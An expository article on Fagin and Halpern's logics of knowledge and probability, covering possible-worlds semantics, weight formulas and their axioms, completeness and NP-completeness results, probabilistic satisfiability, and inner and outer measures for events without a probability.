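# Fagin and Halpern's logics of belief and probability

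## What the logics are for, and the ideas they rest on

Fagin and Halpern's logics of belief and probability are formal languages for describing what a reasoner knows, what it believes and how likely it thinks things are, with rules for proving what follows from those descriptions. Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern, two computer scientists then at IBM's Almaden Research Center, developed them with several co-authors between 1985 and 1994. They drew on mathematical logic, probability theory and a strand of philosophy that analyzes knowledge formally. They intended the logics for systems that have to act on partial information, such as robots, databases and computer networks.

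Someone deciding whether to cycle to work has a forecast but no certainty. Ordinary propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", can express "it will rain or it will snow", but it cannot express "rain is at least twice as likely as snow". The truth of a compound statement in this logic depends only on the truth of its parts, so whether it rains and whether it snows determine the truth of every statement built from "it will rain" and "it will snow". But on a day with rain and no snow, the comparison of likelihoods may have been either true or false that morning.

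The sentence "Ann knows that Bob thinks heads is even money" has the same problem, since how the coin landed does not determine whether Ann knows this. It also nests a claim about Bob's degree of belief inside a claim about Ann's knowledge.

### Worlds and their probabilities

A proposition is a statement that is either true or false, such as "it will rain". A possible world, or state, is a complete way things might be, at which every basic proposition has a truth value. Two basic propositions allow four combinations, and a reasoner who cannot tell which one is actual can spread probability over them, for instance like this:

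| World | Rain | Snow | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| rain only | true | false | 0.5 |
| snow only | false | true | 0.1 |
| sleet | true | true | 0.1 |
| dry | false | false | 0.3 |

The weight of a formula φ, written w(φ), is the probability of the set of worlds where φ is true. Here w(rain) = 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 and w(snow) = 0.2, so the inequality w(rain) ≥ 2w(snow) is true. The weight of "rain or snow" is 0.7, not 0.8, because the sleet world counts only once. Fagin and Halpern's basic idea was to treat such an inequality, called a weight formula, as a statement in its own right.

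The table is a small example of a probability space, which consists of a set of worlds, a collection of subsets of that set called the measurable events, and a probability measure. The collection contains the complement of each of its members and the union of any sequence of them. The measure assigns each measurable event a number between 0 and 1 and assigns 1 to the whole set. The probability of the union of a sequence of non-overlapping events is the sum of their probabilities.

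The collection in the middle matters for what follows because it determines which sets have probabilities. Suppose the forecast was only "70 per cent chance of precipitation". The reasoner then has a probability for the set {rain only, snow only, sleet} and one for {dry}, but no way to divide the first probability among the three outcomes in that set. Rain therefore has no probability in this space, only limits on what its probability could be.

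Probabilists usually assign probabilities to sets of worlds, while logicians usually assign them to sentences. Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, pointed out that the two approaches are compatible, since every sentence picks out the set of worlds where it is true. Sentences add structure, because a language lets us ask how complicated a statement is or whether one statement follows from another.

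### Knowledge as truth in every world an agent cannot rule out

Possible worlds also give a definition of knowledge, which Fagin and Halpern set out at length in a textbook with Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi. The formula K_i φ, read "agent i knows φ", is true at a world when φ is true at every world that i cannot rule out there. For example, suppose an agent is walking in San Francisco on a sunny day and has no news from London. San Francisco is sunny in every world she cannot rule out, but London is sunny in some of them and wet in others. So she knows the weather in San Francisco but not in London.

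*Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) illustrates the definition with a card game. The deck has three cards, A, B and C. Agents 1 and 2 each hold one, and the third lies face down. There are six worlds, one for each deal. In the deal (A, B), agent 1 holds A and agent 2 holds B. Agent 1 cannot distinguish this deal from (A, C), so she knows that agent 2 holds B or C. She also knows that agent 2 does not know whether agent 1 holds A, because in either deal agent 2 sees only her own card, and agent 1's could be either of the other two.

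The model needs worlds that an agent has ruled out. Agent 1, who holds A, knows that the deal is not (B, C). But agent 1 considers the deal (A, C) possible, and in that deal agent 2, who holds C, cannot rule out (B, C). Without the world (B, C), the model would misrepresent what agent 1 knows about agent 2's knowledge.

In the card game, "agent i cannot tell these two worlds apart" is an equivalence relation: each world is related to itself, the relation runs both ways, and it carries over from one pair to the next. The worlds therefore fall into separate cells, and within a cell the agent has the same information everywhere. Five principles follow, which logicians call the S5 properties:

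- If i knows φ and knows that φ implies ψ, then i knows ψ.
- If φ is true at every world of the model, then i knows φ.
- If i knows φ, then φ is true.
- If i knows φ, then i knows that she knows φ.
- If i does not know φ, then i knows that she does not know φ.

The last one surprises people. If i does not know φ, then φ is false at some world u in her cell. She cannot rule out u at any world in the cell, so she does not know φ at any of them. By the definition, she therefore knows that she does not know φ.

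Philosophers have argued strongly against this principle, and the textbook's position is that no single notion of knowledge is right for every purpose. Which principles hold depends on the relation. A father who refuses to consider that his son takes drugs has ruled out a world that may be the actual one, so the third principle fails for him, and most philosophers would call his state belief rather than knowledge.

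The first two principles hold however the relation is changed. Together they imply that every agent knows all the logical consequences of what she knows. No person or program does, and in their 1985 paper on awareness Fagin and Halpern tried to avoid this result.

We can now write Ann's thought about Bob as a formula, using w_B for the weights that Bob assigns. If Ann sees a fair coin land heads and sees that Bob has not looked, then K_A(heads) is true. K_A(w_B(heads) = 1/2) is also true, because Bob's weight for heads is one half at every world Ann cannot rule out.

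### Truth, proof and computation

A formula is satisfiable if it is true at some world of some model, and valid if it is true at every world of every model. The inequality w(rain) ≥ 2w(snow) is satisfiable, as the weather table showed, but it is not valid, because it is false when snow is more likely than rain. The inequality w(rain or snow) ≥ w(rain) is valid. A formula is valid exactly when its negation is not satisfiable, so a method for testing one property also tests the other.

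Logicians want proofs because nobody can inspect every model. An axiom system consists of starting formulas, called axioms, and rules of inference. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. For example, to prove that an agent who knows "p and q" also knows p, we start from the tautology that "p and q" implies p, infer that the agent knows this implication, and apply the first S5 principle. An axiom system is sound if it proves only valid formulas and complete if it proves every valid formula.

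Soundness is usually proved by checking the axioms one at a time. To prove completeness for S5, Fagin and colleagues use a construction that reappears, with changes, throughout this literature. A formula is consistent if the system does not prove its negation. They build a model whose worlds are the consistent sets of formulas that cannot be enlarged without becoming inconsistent. At world V, agent i considers world W possible exactly when W contains every φ for which K_i φ is in V. They then show that a formula is true at a world of this model if and only if it belongs to that world. Every consistent formula belongs to some world, so every consistent formula is true somewhere in the model. The negation of a valid formula is true nowhere, so the negation is inconsistent, which means the valid formula has a proof.

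A logic is decidable if some algorithm always halts and correctly determines whether any given formula is valid. The algorithm may still be slow. A problem is in the class NP if each "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the input's length. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability in ordinary propositional logic, where the certificate is an assignment of truth values that makes the formula true. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for this problem.

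### Before Fagin and Halpern

Gaifman and Snir credit the philosopher Rudolf Carnap with starting the systematic study of probabilities on formal sentences, in work that includes *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). They note that his language had names for individuals and finitely many one-place predicates (such as "is red"), but no "for all" or "there exists". He also required the probabilities to be symmetric, which they call extremely restrictive.

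Gaifman (1964), in *Concerning measures in first order calculi*, moved to a full first-order language, with quantifiers, and to arbitrary probabilities. The difficulty is assigning probabilities to "there exists" statements. In the version that Gaifman and Snir later used, where the objects are the natural numbers, the probability that some object has a property is the least upper bound, over all finite lists of objects, of the probability that at least one object in the list has it. For example, in an endless run of fair coin tosses, the probability of at least one head in the first k tosses is 1 − 1/2^k. The least upper bound of these numbers is 1, so "some toss lands heads" has probability 1. Dana Scott and Peter Krauss extended Gaifman's work considerably in 1966.

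In this tradition the probability function is not part of the language. It assigns numbers to sentences, but no sentence is about those numbers. This suits the question posed in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), a much later continuation of Gaifman's approach: if some sentences have given probabilities, what probabilities should the others have?

Nils Nilsson, an artificial intelligence researcher at Stanford, had taken up that question with expert systems in mind, programs whose rules came from human specialists and were seldom certain. In *Probabilistic Logic* (1986), he listed the sentences of interest and worked out which combinations of truth values were consistent. He treated each consistent combination as a set of possible worlds, and took the probability of a sentence to be the sum of the probabilities of the sets in which it is true.

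His first example has the sentences P, "if P then Q", and Q. Four combinations are consistent. Let a be the probability that P and Q are both true, b that only P is, c that only Q is, and d that neither is. "If P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is not, so b = 1 − w(if P then Q), and hence

a = w(P) − b = w(P) + w(if P then Q) − 1.

The weight of Q is a + c. Nothing in the premises determines c, which can be anything from 0 up to 1 − w(P). Therefore

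w(P) + w(if P then Q) − 1 ≤ w(Q) ≤ w(if P then Q).

If w(P) = 0.8 and w(if P then Q) = 0.9, the probability of Q lies between 0.7 and 0.9. The lower limit follows from a general theorem that Patrick Suppes proved in 1966. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) states it, the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion (one minus its probability) is never more than the sum of the uncertainties of its premises.

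For larger problems, the bounds come from linear programming, the standard technique for finding the maximum and minimum of a linear quantity under linear constraints. To get a single answer, Nilsson suggested choosing the distribution with maximum entropy, which adds the least information to the premises. In the example, this makes c and d equal and gives w(Q) = 0.8. A dozen sentences can have 2^12 = 4,096 consistent combinations, and Nilsson considered the exact method impractical from about that size, so he offered approximations.

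Nilsson described the probability of a sentence as its truth value, somewhere between false and true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces an objection to this description to Alfred Tarski and Ernest Adams. The truth value of "φ and ψ" should depend only on the truth values of φ and ψ, but its probability depends on more than the probabilities of φ and ψ. In a single toss of a fair coin, heads and tails each have probability 1/2, yet "heads and heads" has probability 1/2 and "heads and tails" has probability 0. I think the objection is right that probabilities shouldn't be called truth values, but it doesn't affect Nilsson's calculations, since he adds up probabilities over worlds and never computes a sentence's probability from those of its parts.

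Nilsson's method had no formal language in which to prove things about probability. Its input is a list of ordinary sentences with numbers (or upper and lower bounds) beside them, and its output is another number or pair of bounds. "Rain is at least twice as likely as snow" cannot be one of these sentences, so nobody can negate it, join it to another claim with "or", or put it inside a claim about what Ann knows. The method also has no axioms, and each problem needs a new calculation. Halpern and Michael Rabin had proposed a logic with a "likelihood" operator in 1983, but Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo's *A logic for reasoning about probabilities* (1988) turned the propositional part of Nilsson's scheme into a logic with formulas about probability and a complete set of axioms. It kept the two ordinary truth values and moved the numbers inside the formulas, so w(rain) ≥ 1/2 is either true or false.

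### The papers and the disputes

The main papers, by year of first publication, with the question each one addressed:

- 1985, Fagin and Halpern, *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*: how can a logic describe agents who miss consequences of what they believe?
- 1988, with a full version in 1990, Fagin and colleagues: what are the laws of linear inequalities between probabilities, and how hard is it to test whether a set of them can hold together? (NP-complete, so in that sense no harder than propositional logic.)
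- 1988, with a full version in 1994, Fagin and Halpern (1994), in *Reasoning about knowledge and probability*: how do knowledge and probability fit together when there are several agents?
- 1989, Fagin and Halpern, *Uncertainty, Belief, and Probability*: what can a reasoner say about an event that has no probability, and how does the answer relate to Dempster-Shafer theory, which replaces probabilities with lower bounds?
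- 1989, Halpern, *An Analysis of First-Order Logics of Probability*: do "most birds fly" and "this bird probably flies" need different models?
- 1989, Halpern and Mark Tuttle, *Knowledge, Probability, and Adversaries*: which probability should an agent use when part of the situation is not a matter of chance?
- 1990, Halpern and Fagin, *Two Views of Belief*: is a degree of belief in Dempster-Shafer theory a bound on a probability, or a measure of evidence?

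Several of these questions are disputed, including whether a degree of belief is a single number. Nilsson gave the usual argument for using an interval instead. A doctor who has good reason to think that a treatment works half the time knows more than a doctor who has no idea, and assigning both a probability of 1/2 hides this difference. With an interval, the second doctor's bounds would be 0 and 1. A strict Bayesian, who holds that every reasoner starts from one probability function and updates it on evidence, replies that the difference will show up in how each doctor responds to new cases, and that one number is enough for now.

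Another idea is the distinction between probabilities over individuals and probabilities over possible worlds. "Nine birds in ten fly" is about a proportion of birds and can be true in a single world. "Tweety probably flies" needs probabilities over worlds, because in any one world Tweety either flies or does not. Halpern gave each kind of statement its own first-order logic, and both are still under study. In *On the complexity of first-order logics of probability*, Speranski and Grefenshtein (2026) showed that small fragments of the two logics, without addition or multiplication, already meet the complexity lower bounds previously proved for the full logics.

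Modellers also disagree about whether knowing something differs from giving it probability 1. In an infinite sequence of coin tosses, "some toss lands heads" has probability 1, but the world where every toss lands tails is still possible. If the agent has not ruled that world out, she gives probability 1 to a head coming up but does not know that one will. A modeller who sees no use for this distinction can define knowledge as probability 1, but then an agent can "know" something false.

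## A number for every event: the propositional logic of linear inequalities

There are many arguments for the strict Bayesian's position that a degree of belief is a single number and obeys the laws of probability. Halpern and Pucella, in *Characterizing and Reasoning about Probabilistic and Non-Probabilistic Expectation*, name Cox, Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage among the writers who argued that this is the only rational way to represent uncertainty. Ramsey and de Finetti argued from bets. Suppose Ann will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and also 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. Someone can sell her both for $1.20, and exactly one will pay out, so she loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. If Ann is willing to buy or sell at the prices she names, she can avoid guaranteed losses of this kind only if those prices obey the laws of probability.

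Halpern and Pucella suggest that the most controversial assumption in all these arguments is that one number can completely describe how uncertain an event is.

In their 1988 paper with Nimrod Megiddo and its 1990 journal version, Fagin and Halpern left this question open and asked how to reason if every event has a probability. (They also treated events that have none, which requires different axioms.) They found that ordinary two-valued logic is enough, provided the formulas are about the probabilities. The mathematics is the same whether the probabilities represent someone's beliefs or observed frequencies.

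### What the formulas can express

The language starts from basic propositions such as "rain" and "wind", and from the ordinary formulas we build from them with ∧ ("and") and ¬ ("not"). A term is a sum of weights, each multiplied by a number, such as 2w(rain) + w(wind). A basic weight formula is an inequality between a term and a number, such as 2w(rain) + w(wind) ≥ 1. Weight formulas are these inequalities and whatever we build from them with "and", "or" and "not".

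Other comparisons are abbreviations. The formula w(rain) ≥ 2w(snow) stands for w(rain) − 2w(snow) ≥ 0, a strict "less than" is the negation of "at least", and an equation is two inequalities joined by "and". Whole-number coefficients are enough, because w(rain) ≥ 2/3 is the same condition as 3w(rain) ≥ 2.

A sum of weights is easiest to read as the expected payoff of a gamble, since it isn't the strength of any one belief. A gamble that pays two dollars if it rains and one dollar if it is windy has an expected payoff of 2w(rain) + w(wind), so the formula above is true exactly when the gamble pays at least a dollar on average. *A Probabilistic Logic Based on the Acceptability of Gambles* (Gillett, Scherl and Shafer, 2006) builds a logic out of gambles like this one.

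A model of the language is a probability space together with a truth value for every basic proposition at every world. To evaluate a basic weight formula, we compute each weight, do the arithmetic and check the inequality. "And", "or" and "not" then work as usual. A weight formula is true or false of the model as a whole, whereas "rain" is true at some worlds and false at others. The basic language therefore doesn't mix the two or put weight formulas inside w. Nesting them becomes necessary only when one agent has beliefs about another's beliefs.

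Having "or" and "not" between inequalities adds real expressive power. Consider "rain is either very likely or very unlikely", which is w(rain) ≤ 1/10 or w(rain) ≥ 9/10. No list of linear inequalities can express this, however long it is. If a list holds in a model where rain has weight 1/10 and also in one where it has weight 9/10, it holds in the half-and-half mixture of the two, where rain has weight 1/2. Gillett and colleagues make this comparison with their own logic, which has no "or" between its sentences. (The example they use, "between 0.3 and 0.5, or between 0.5 and 0.7", is unlucky, because the two ranges join up into a single one.)

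### The axioms

The axiom system has three parts. One is ordinary propositional logic, in which every tautology is an axiom and we may infer g from f and "f implies g". This part ignores what is inside an inequality, so we can use it to prove "w(rain) ≥ 1/2 or not w(rain) ≥ 1/2" but nothing specific to probability.

The next part consists of four axioms about weights:

- w(φ) ≥ 0.
- w(true) = 1, where "true" is a formula that holds at every world.
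- w(φ ∧ ψ) + w(φ ∧ ¬ψ) = w(φ).
- w(φ) = w(ψ) whenever φ and ψ are equivalent in propositional logic.

The axioms about 0 and 1 set the scale. The third axiom, additivity, is the most useful because it lets us split the weight of any event between the part where ψ holds and the part where it doesn't. The last axiom gives equivalent formulas equal weight, so "rain and wind" must have the same weight as "wind and rain". This demands a lot of a reasoner, because it applies even to pairs of formulas whose equivalence would take a computer years to discover.

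The remaining part is about arithmetic. Halpern and Pucella's *A Logic for Reasoning about Upper Probabilities* describes it as a single axiom covering all valid formulas about linear inequalities, meaning those that are true for all real values of the variables. Van der Meyden's *Knowledge and Probability* gives as one example that x + y ≥ 1 and 2x + y ≥ 0 together imply 3x + 2y ≥ 1. Replacing each variable with a weight turns this into an axiom.

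If taking "everything valid" as an axiom seems like cheating, an explicit list of rules can replace it. *Reasoning with Probabilities* (Pacuit and Sack 2009) uses a version with six rules. The first five let us reorder the terms of a sum, add or drop a term with coefficient 0, multiply both sides by a positive number, add two inequalities, and weaken the bound on the right. The sixth is that for any term t and number c, either t ≥ c or t ≤ c. People who doubt that beliefs are single numbers have reason to object to the sixth rule, though it looks the least controversial.

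In *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023), Ibeling, Icard and colleagues gave a new finite axiom system for a language that compares sums of probabilities. They also proved that no finite system exists for a language that can only compare single probabilities, as in "rain is at least as likely as wind".

### Rain and wind, by proof

Suppose w(rain) = 2/3 and w(wind) = 2/3. How likely is a day with both? The axioms give bounds in four steps.

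1. Additivity, with "true" for φ and rain for ψ, gives w(true ∧ rain) + w(true ∧ ¬rain) = w(true). Since "true ∧ rain" is equivalent to "rain", and w(true) = 1, this becomes w(rain) + w(¬rain) = 1. Hence w(¬rain) = 1/3.
2. Additivity also gives w(rain ∧ wind) + w(rain ∧ ¬wind) = w(rain) = 2/3. The second weight is at least 0, so w(rain ∧ wind) ≤ 2/3.
3. The same argument applied to dry days gives w(¬rain ∧ wind) ≤ w(¬rain) = 1/3.
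4. Splitting windy days into wet and dry ones gives w(rain ∧ wind) + w(¬rain ∧ wind) = w(wind) = 2/3. By step 3 the dry part is at most 1/3, so w(rain ∧ wind) ≥ 1/3.

Thus the weight of "rain and wind" lies between 1/3 and 2/3. (Step 4 uses the equivalence axiom to swap the order of "wind" and "rain".) The proof shows that these bounds are correct, but not whether narrower ones could be proved.

### The same answer from four unknowns

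An atom is a formula that settles every basic proposition one way or the other. Two propositions give four atoms, no two of which can be true together. Call the weights of the four a (rain and wind), b (rain only), c (wind only) and d (neither). The premises become

a + b = 2/3, a + c = 2/3, a + b + c + d = 1,

with all four at least 0. Solving for the others in terms of a gives b = c = 2/3 − a and d = a − 1/3. Since b can't be negative, a is at most 2/3, and since d can't be negative, a is at least 1/3. This is a linear program small enough to do by hand, and each value of a in that range gives an actual model. Three of them:

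| World | Least overlap | Independence | Greatest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| rain and wind | 1/3 | 4/9 | 2/3 |
| rain only | 1/3 | 2/9 | 0 |
| wind only | 1/3 | 2/9 | 0 |
| neither | 0 | 1/9 | 1/3 |

The two outer columns show that the proof's bounds cannot be tightened. The premises are true in both columns and the axioms are sound, so no proof from these premises can raise the lower bound above 1/3 or reduce the upper bound below 2/3.

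### Why every valid formula has a proof

The completeness proof for knowledge built one large model whose worlds were maximal consistent sets of formulas. Halpern and Pucella explain why applying the same method directly to weights fails. The infinite list w(rain) > 0, w(rain) ≤ 1, w(rain) ≤ 1/2, w(rain) ≤ 1/3, and so on counts as consistent, because any finite selection from it has a model in which rain has some tiny weight. But no model makes the whole list true, because no positive number is below every 1/n. No assignment of probabilities could therefore satisfy a maximal consistent set that contains the list.

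Fagin and colleagues avoided the problem by working on one formula at a time. They needed to show that if a weight formula f has no model, then the axioms prove ¬f. Propositional reasoning turns f into a list of alternatives joined by "or", each a string of inequalities joined by "and", so they only had to refute each alternative. Additivity and the equivalence axiom then allow every weight to be replaced by a sum of weights of atoms. In the example, w(rain) becomes a + b. With n basic propositions there are 2^n atoms, so each alternative becomes a system of linear inequalities in 2^n unknowns.

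We add to this system the requirements that each unknown is at least 0 and that the unknowns sum to 1. Without these requirements, some systems have solutions that correspond to no model. For instance, the equations w(rain) = 1/2 and w(¬rain) = 0 can both hold if we treat the two weights as unrelated numbers. With the requirements, any solution gives a model that has one world per atom, and each world has the probability that the solution assigns to its atom.

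So if f has no model, the system has no solution. The statement that these inequalities can't all hold is then a valid formula about linear inequalities, and hence an axiom. The added requirements are theorems, by the axioms about weights. Together, these prove that f is false.

The refutation has a concrete form. When a system of linear inequalities has no solution, we can always multiply its members by suitable nonnegative numbers and add them up to get an absurdity such as 0 ≥ 1 (this is a version of a result called Farkas' lemma). Take the claim that rain and wind each have weight 2/3 but "rain and wind" has weight less than 1/3:

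| Inequality | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| a + b ≥ 2/3 | weight of rain |
| a + c ≥ 2/3 | weight of wind |
| −a − b − c − d ≥ −1 | w(true) = 1 |
| d ≥ 0 | no weight is negative |
| −a > −1/3 | the claim to refute |

The left side cancels to 0, and the right side is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 + 0 − 1/3 = 0, so the sum is 0 > 0. The inequality axioms permit each addition, so the table is close to a formal proof. With many propositions, though, a refutation written over atoms can become exponentially long, so completeness guarantees that a proof exists but not that anybody could write it down.

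### A few worlds are enough

Listing all the atoms is impractical for even modest problems, since 100 basic propositions have more than 10^30 atoms. Fagin and colleagues proved a small-model theorem that makes this unnecessary. If a weight formula containing k basic inequalities has any model, it has one with at most k + 1 worlds.

To see why, we start from a model of the formula, of any size, and note the value that the left side of each of the k inequalities takes there. Fixing these k values and keeping the total probability at 1 gives k + 1 linear equations. As long as these equations hold, every inequality keeps its truth value, and so does the formula. If more than k + 1 atoms have positive probability, linear algebra guarantees that we can shift probability among them while preserving all the equations. We shift until some atom's probability reaches 0, discard that atom, and repeat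 until at most k + 1 remain.

The table of rain and wind shows one such shift. The independence column uses four worlds, and the premises and the total give three equations. Subtracting 2/9 from both "rain only" and "wind only" and adding 2/9 to both "rain and wind" and "neither" leaves all three sums unchanged and gives the right-hand column, which uses only two worlds.

The numbers must also be short enough to write down. If a system of r constraints has whole-number coefficients of at most l bits each, and it has a nonnegative solution, then it has one with at most r positive entries, each a fraction of at most 2(rl + r log₂ r + 1) bits. Fagin and colleagues sketched a proof of this bound, and Kokkinis (2017) gives a detailed one in *The Complexity of Satisfiability in Non-Iterated and Iterated Probabilistic Logics*.

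This puts satisfiability in NP. The certificate is a list of at most k + 1 worlds with their truth values and probabilities. A computer can check it by adding up the probabilities of the worlds where each φ is true and testing the inequalities. For a formula with 100 propositions and 20 inequalities, the list has 21 worlds. An ordinary formula φ is satisfiable exactly when w(φ) > 0 is satisfiable, so the problem is also at least as hard as propositional satisfiability, and therefore NP-complete.

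Some people require probabilities to add up only over finitely many disjoint events, not over infinite sequences of them. The theorem also shows that this choice doesn't affect which formulas are valid, because every satisfiable formula has a finite model.

Bläser, Dörfler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probabilistic and Causal Satisfiability* that the small-model property disappears when the language gains a summation sign, which lets a short formula abbreviate a sum of exponentially many probabilities. In the language of weight formulas we have to write such a sum out in full, which makes the formula long enough for the small-model bound to allow the extra worlds.

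Deciding whether a formula has a model is NP-complete. To show that a conclusion follows from some premises, we have to show that the premises and the negated conclusion have no model together, and nobody knows a certificate for this that is always short. A wrong inference is therefore easy to refute with a counterexample of a few worlds, while a correct one may be hard to confirm.

### Probabilistic satisfiability, and what "no harder" means

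Also in 1988, George Georgakopoulos, Dimitris Kavvadias and Christos Papadimitriou studied a problem close to Nilsson's, known as probabilistic satisfiability or PSAT. The input is a list of k clauses (basic propositions or their negations joined by "or") with a probability for each. The question is whether some probability distribution over truth assignments gives every clause its stated probability. They proved this problem NP-complete, and they too needed only distributions that give positive probability to at most k + 1 truth assignments.

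*Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) derives that number by putting the shifting argument in geometric form, using a theorem of Carathéodory. Each truth assignment makes some of the k clauses true and others false, so we can record it as a point with k coordinates, each 0 or 1. A distribution over assignments gives a mixture of such points, and in k dimensions any mixture of points is also a mixture of at most k + 1 of them.

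An instance of PSAT translates directly into a weight formula, with an equation w(clause) = p for each clause and the equations joined by "and". Most weight formulas have no such direct translation back into PSAT, so the language of Fagin and colleagues is much more expressive. It also has a proof system, and its worst-case complexity is the same as PSAT's.

Both results indicate that reasoning about probability is no harder in the worst case than reasoning in propositional logic, but this comparison is misleading for some easier cases. Fast algorithms for ordinary satisfiability have been known for decades when every clause has at most two literals. PSAT remains NP-hard under this restriction, a result for which *On the Complexity of the Numerically Definite Syllogistic and Related Fragments* cites Georgakopoulos and his co-authors.

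Map colouring shows where the difficulty comes from. Deciding whether a map can be coloured red, green and blue so that neighbouring countries differ is NP-complete. For each country we introduce three propositions, one per colour. We give probability 1 to clauses such as "not both red and green" for each country and "not both red" for each pair of neighbours. These clauses have two members each, and leaving every country uncoloured satisfies them all. We then require each country to be red, green and blue with probability 1/3 each. Because the colours exclude one another, every country now has a colour with probability 1, so any distribution that meets the conditions must include a world with a correct colouring. Conversely, if there is a correct colouring, rotating its colours gives three worlds, and assigning each probability 1/3 meets every condition. The probability conditions therefore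 let us require at least one of three propositions to hold, which two-member clauses alone can't do.

In practice, programs avoid listing all the truth assignments. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* uses column generation, which starts with a linear program of k + 1 columns, each representing a truth assignment, and adds more columns as it goes. *A Logic-based Tractable Approximation of Probability* (2022) instead accepts a weaker answer by limiting how deeply the reasoner may split into cases. It shows that for each fixed depth, the corresponding satisfiability problem takes only polynomial time, although that time grows exponentially with the depth.

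### Wide intervals

Someone who asks how likely rain and wind are together may be disappointed to hear "somewhere between 1/3 and 2/3". The range can be even wider with more premises of the same kind. Suppose ten components of a machine each work with probability 0.9. Then the probability that all ten work can be anything from 0 to 0.9. It is 0 if no two components ever fail together, since the ten failure probabilities of 0.1 then add up to 1, and 0.9 if the components always fail together.

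The defence of these wide intervals is that the premises allow them. Each extreme holds in some model of the premises, so any narrower answer would be an invalid inference, and anyone who wants one has to add an assumption. The usual assumption is independence, which gives 0.9^10, or about 0.35, for the machine, and 4/9 for rain and wind. The maximum-entropy rule that Nilsson suggested gives the same two answers when the separate probabilities are the only premises. But storms tend to bring rain and wind together, which makes 4/9 too low, and parts that share a power supply don't fail independently.

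This defence seems right for the logic. It also has a practical advantage, since an interval that follows from some premises still follows when we add more. If we learn that w(rain ∧ wind) ≥ 1/2, the interval narrows to between 1/2 and 2/3, and everything already proved still holds. The maximum-entropy answer changes from 4/9 to 1/2, so 4/9 was a guess that the new information overturned. Gillett and colleagues list the ability to add premises without redoing old work as an advantage of Fagin and colleagues' logic over Nilsson's method.

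Independence is awkward to state in general in this logic because w(rain ∧ wind) = w(rain)w(wind) contains a product. When one of the weights is known, the equation becomes linear. For example, if w(rain) = 2/3, independence is 3w(rain ∧ wind) = 2w(wind). When neither is known, the language needs multiplication, which increases the logic's complexity.

A different objection is harder to meet. Halpern and Pucella use a bag of 100 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 70 are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. From the premises w(red) = 0.3 and w(blue) + w(yellow) = 0.7, all that follows about blue is that its weight is between 0 and 0.7. Although this interval looks like a fair description of someone who knows nothing more, w(blue) is one particular number in every model. The interval reflects our ignorance of which number it is, and cannot describe a person who has no such number.

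The sixth inequality rule makes "w(blue) ≥ w(yellow) or w(yellow) ≥ w(blue)" a theorem. This is harmless as a statement about the bag, which contains a definite number of marbles of each colour. As a statement about a person's beliefs, it requires her either to rank the two colours or to consider them equally likely. A strict Bayesian will accept this and probably add that the sensible choice is 0.35 each. Others will answer that she may have no ranking, which is different from considering them equally likely.

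Gillett and colleagues state the same disagreement in terms of bets. If the acceptable gambles are those with nonnegative expected value under some probability distribution, then whenever a gamble is unacceptable, the gamble with every gain and loss reversed is acceptable. They see no reason why a cautious person must accept one of the two, and they offer a second reading of their logic on which she can refuse both. For example, if Ann will buy a ticket on rain for at most 40 cents and sell one for at least 60, and sets the same prices for tickets on no rain, nobody can arrange a sure loss for her. The betting argument rules out prices that guarantee a loss, but only someone who has already agreed to buy and sell at the same price needs a single number for each event.

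Little of the logic depends on additivity. In Halpern and Pucella's logic of upper probabilities, a reasoner has a set of probability measures, and an event's number is the highest that any of them gives it. Halpern and Pucella kept the formulas, the propositional axioms, the arithmetic and the other three axioms about weights. They had to replace only additivity, with a more complicated axiom about how events cover one another, and satisfiability is still NP-complete.

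## An interval where information is missing: events without a probability

A probability space may leave some sets off its list of measurable events, as the precipitation forecast did with rain. Mathematicians mostly encounter such sets on the real line, where no reasonable definition of length covers every set of points, and regard them as a technical nuisance. Fagin and Halpern use them in *Uncertainty, Belief, and Probability* (1989, journal version 1991) to represent events that a reasoner cannot assess. For the bag of marbles, "red" has probability 0.3 and "blue or yellow" has probability 0.7, but "blue" has no probability, so the reasoner doesn't have to say whether blue is likelier than yellow.

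### Ron's suits

In their example, a man called Ron owns two blue suits and two grey ones. Each day he tosses a fair coin to choose the colour, then takes the rightmost suit of that colour from the rack. Both blue suits are single-breasted. One grey suit is single-breasted and the other is double-breasted. Ron's wife Susan knows his method and follows fashion, so she makes sure the grey suit she prefers is on the right. We know nothing about her current taste. How likely is Ron to wear a single-breasted suit?

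There are four worlds, one for each suit. The coin gives probability 1/2 to the set of blue suits and 1/2 to the set of grey suits. Together with the empty set and the whole set, these are all the measurable events. The set of three single-breasted suits isn't among them, but we can approximate it from inside and from outside. For a probability measure μ and any set A, the inner and outer measures are

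μ_in(A) = the largest μ(B) over measurable events B contained in A,

μ_out(A) = the smallest μ(B) over measurable events B that contain A.

The largest measurable event inside "single-breasted" is "blue", so the inner measure of "single-breasted" is 1/2. The only measurable event that contains "single-breasted" is the whole set, so its outer measure is 1.

| Event | Inner measure | Outer measure |
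|---|---|---|
| blue | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| single-breasted | 1/2 | 1 |
| double-breasted | 0 | 1/2 |

The outer measure of an event A is always 1 minus the inner measure of its complement, because a measurable event contains A exactly when its own complement lies outside A. Unlike probabilities, the inner measures of an event and its complement can add up to less than 1. "Single-breasted" and "double-breasted" have inner measures 1/2 and 0, although Ron certainly wears one or the other. The remaining 1/2 is the probability of "grey", which the coin doesn't divide between the two grey suits.

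If Susan puts the single-breasted grey suit on the right with probability q, then Ron wears a single-breasted suit with probability 1/2 + q/2. We don't know q, but letting it range from 0 to 1 gives the same interval, from 1/2 to 1.

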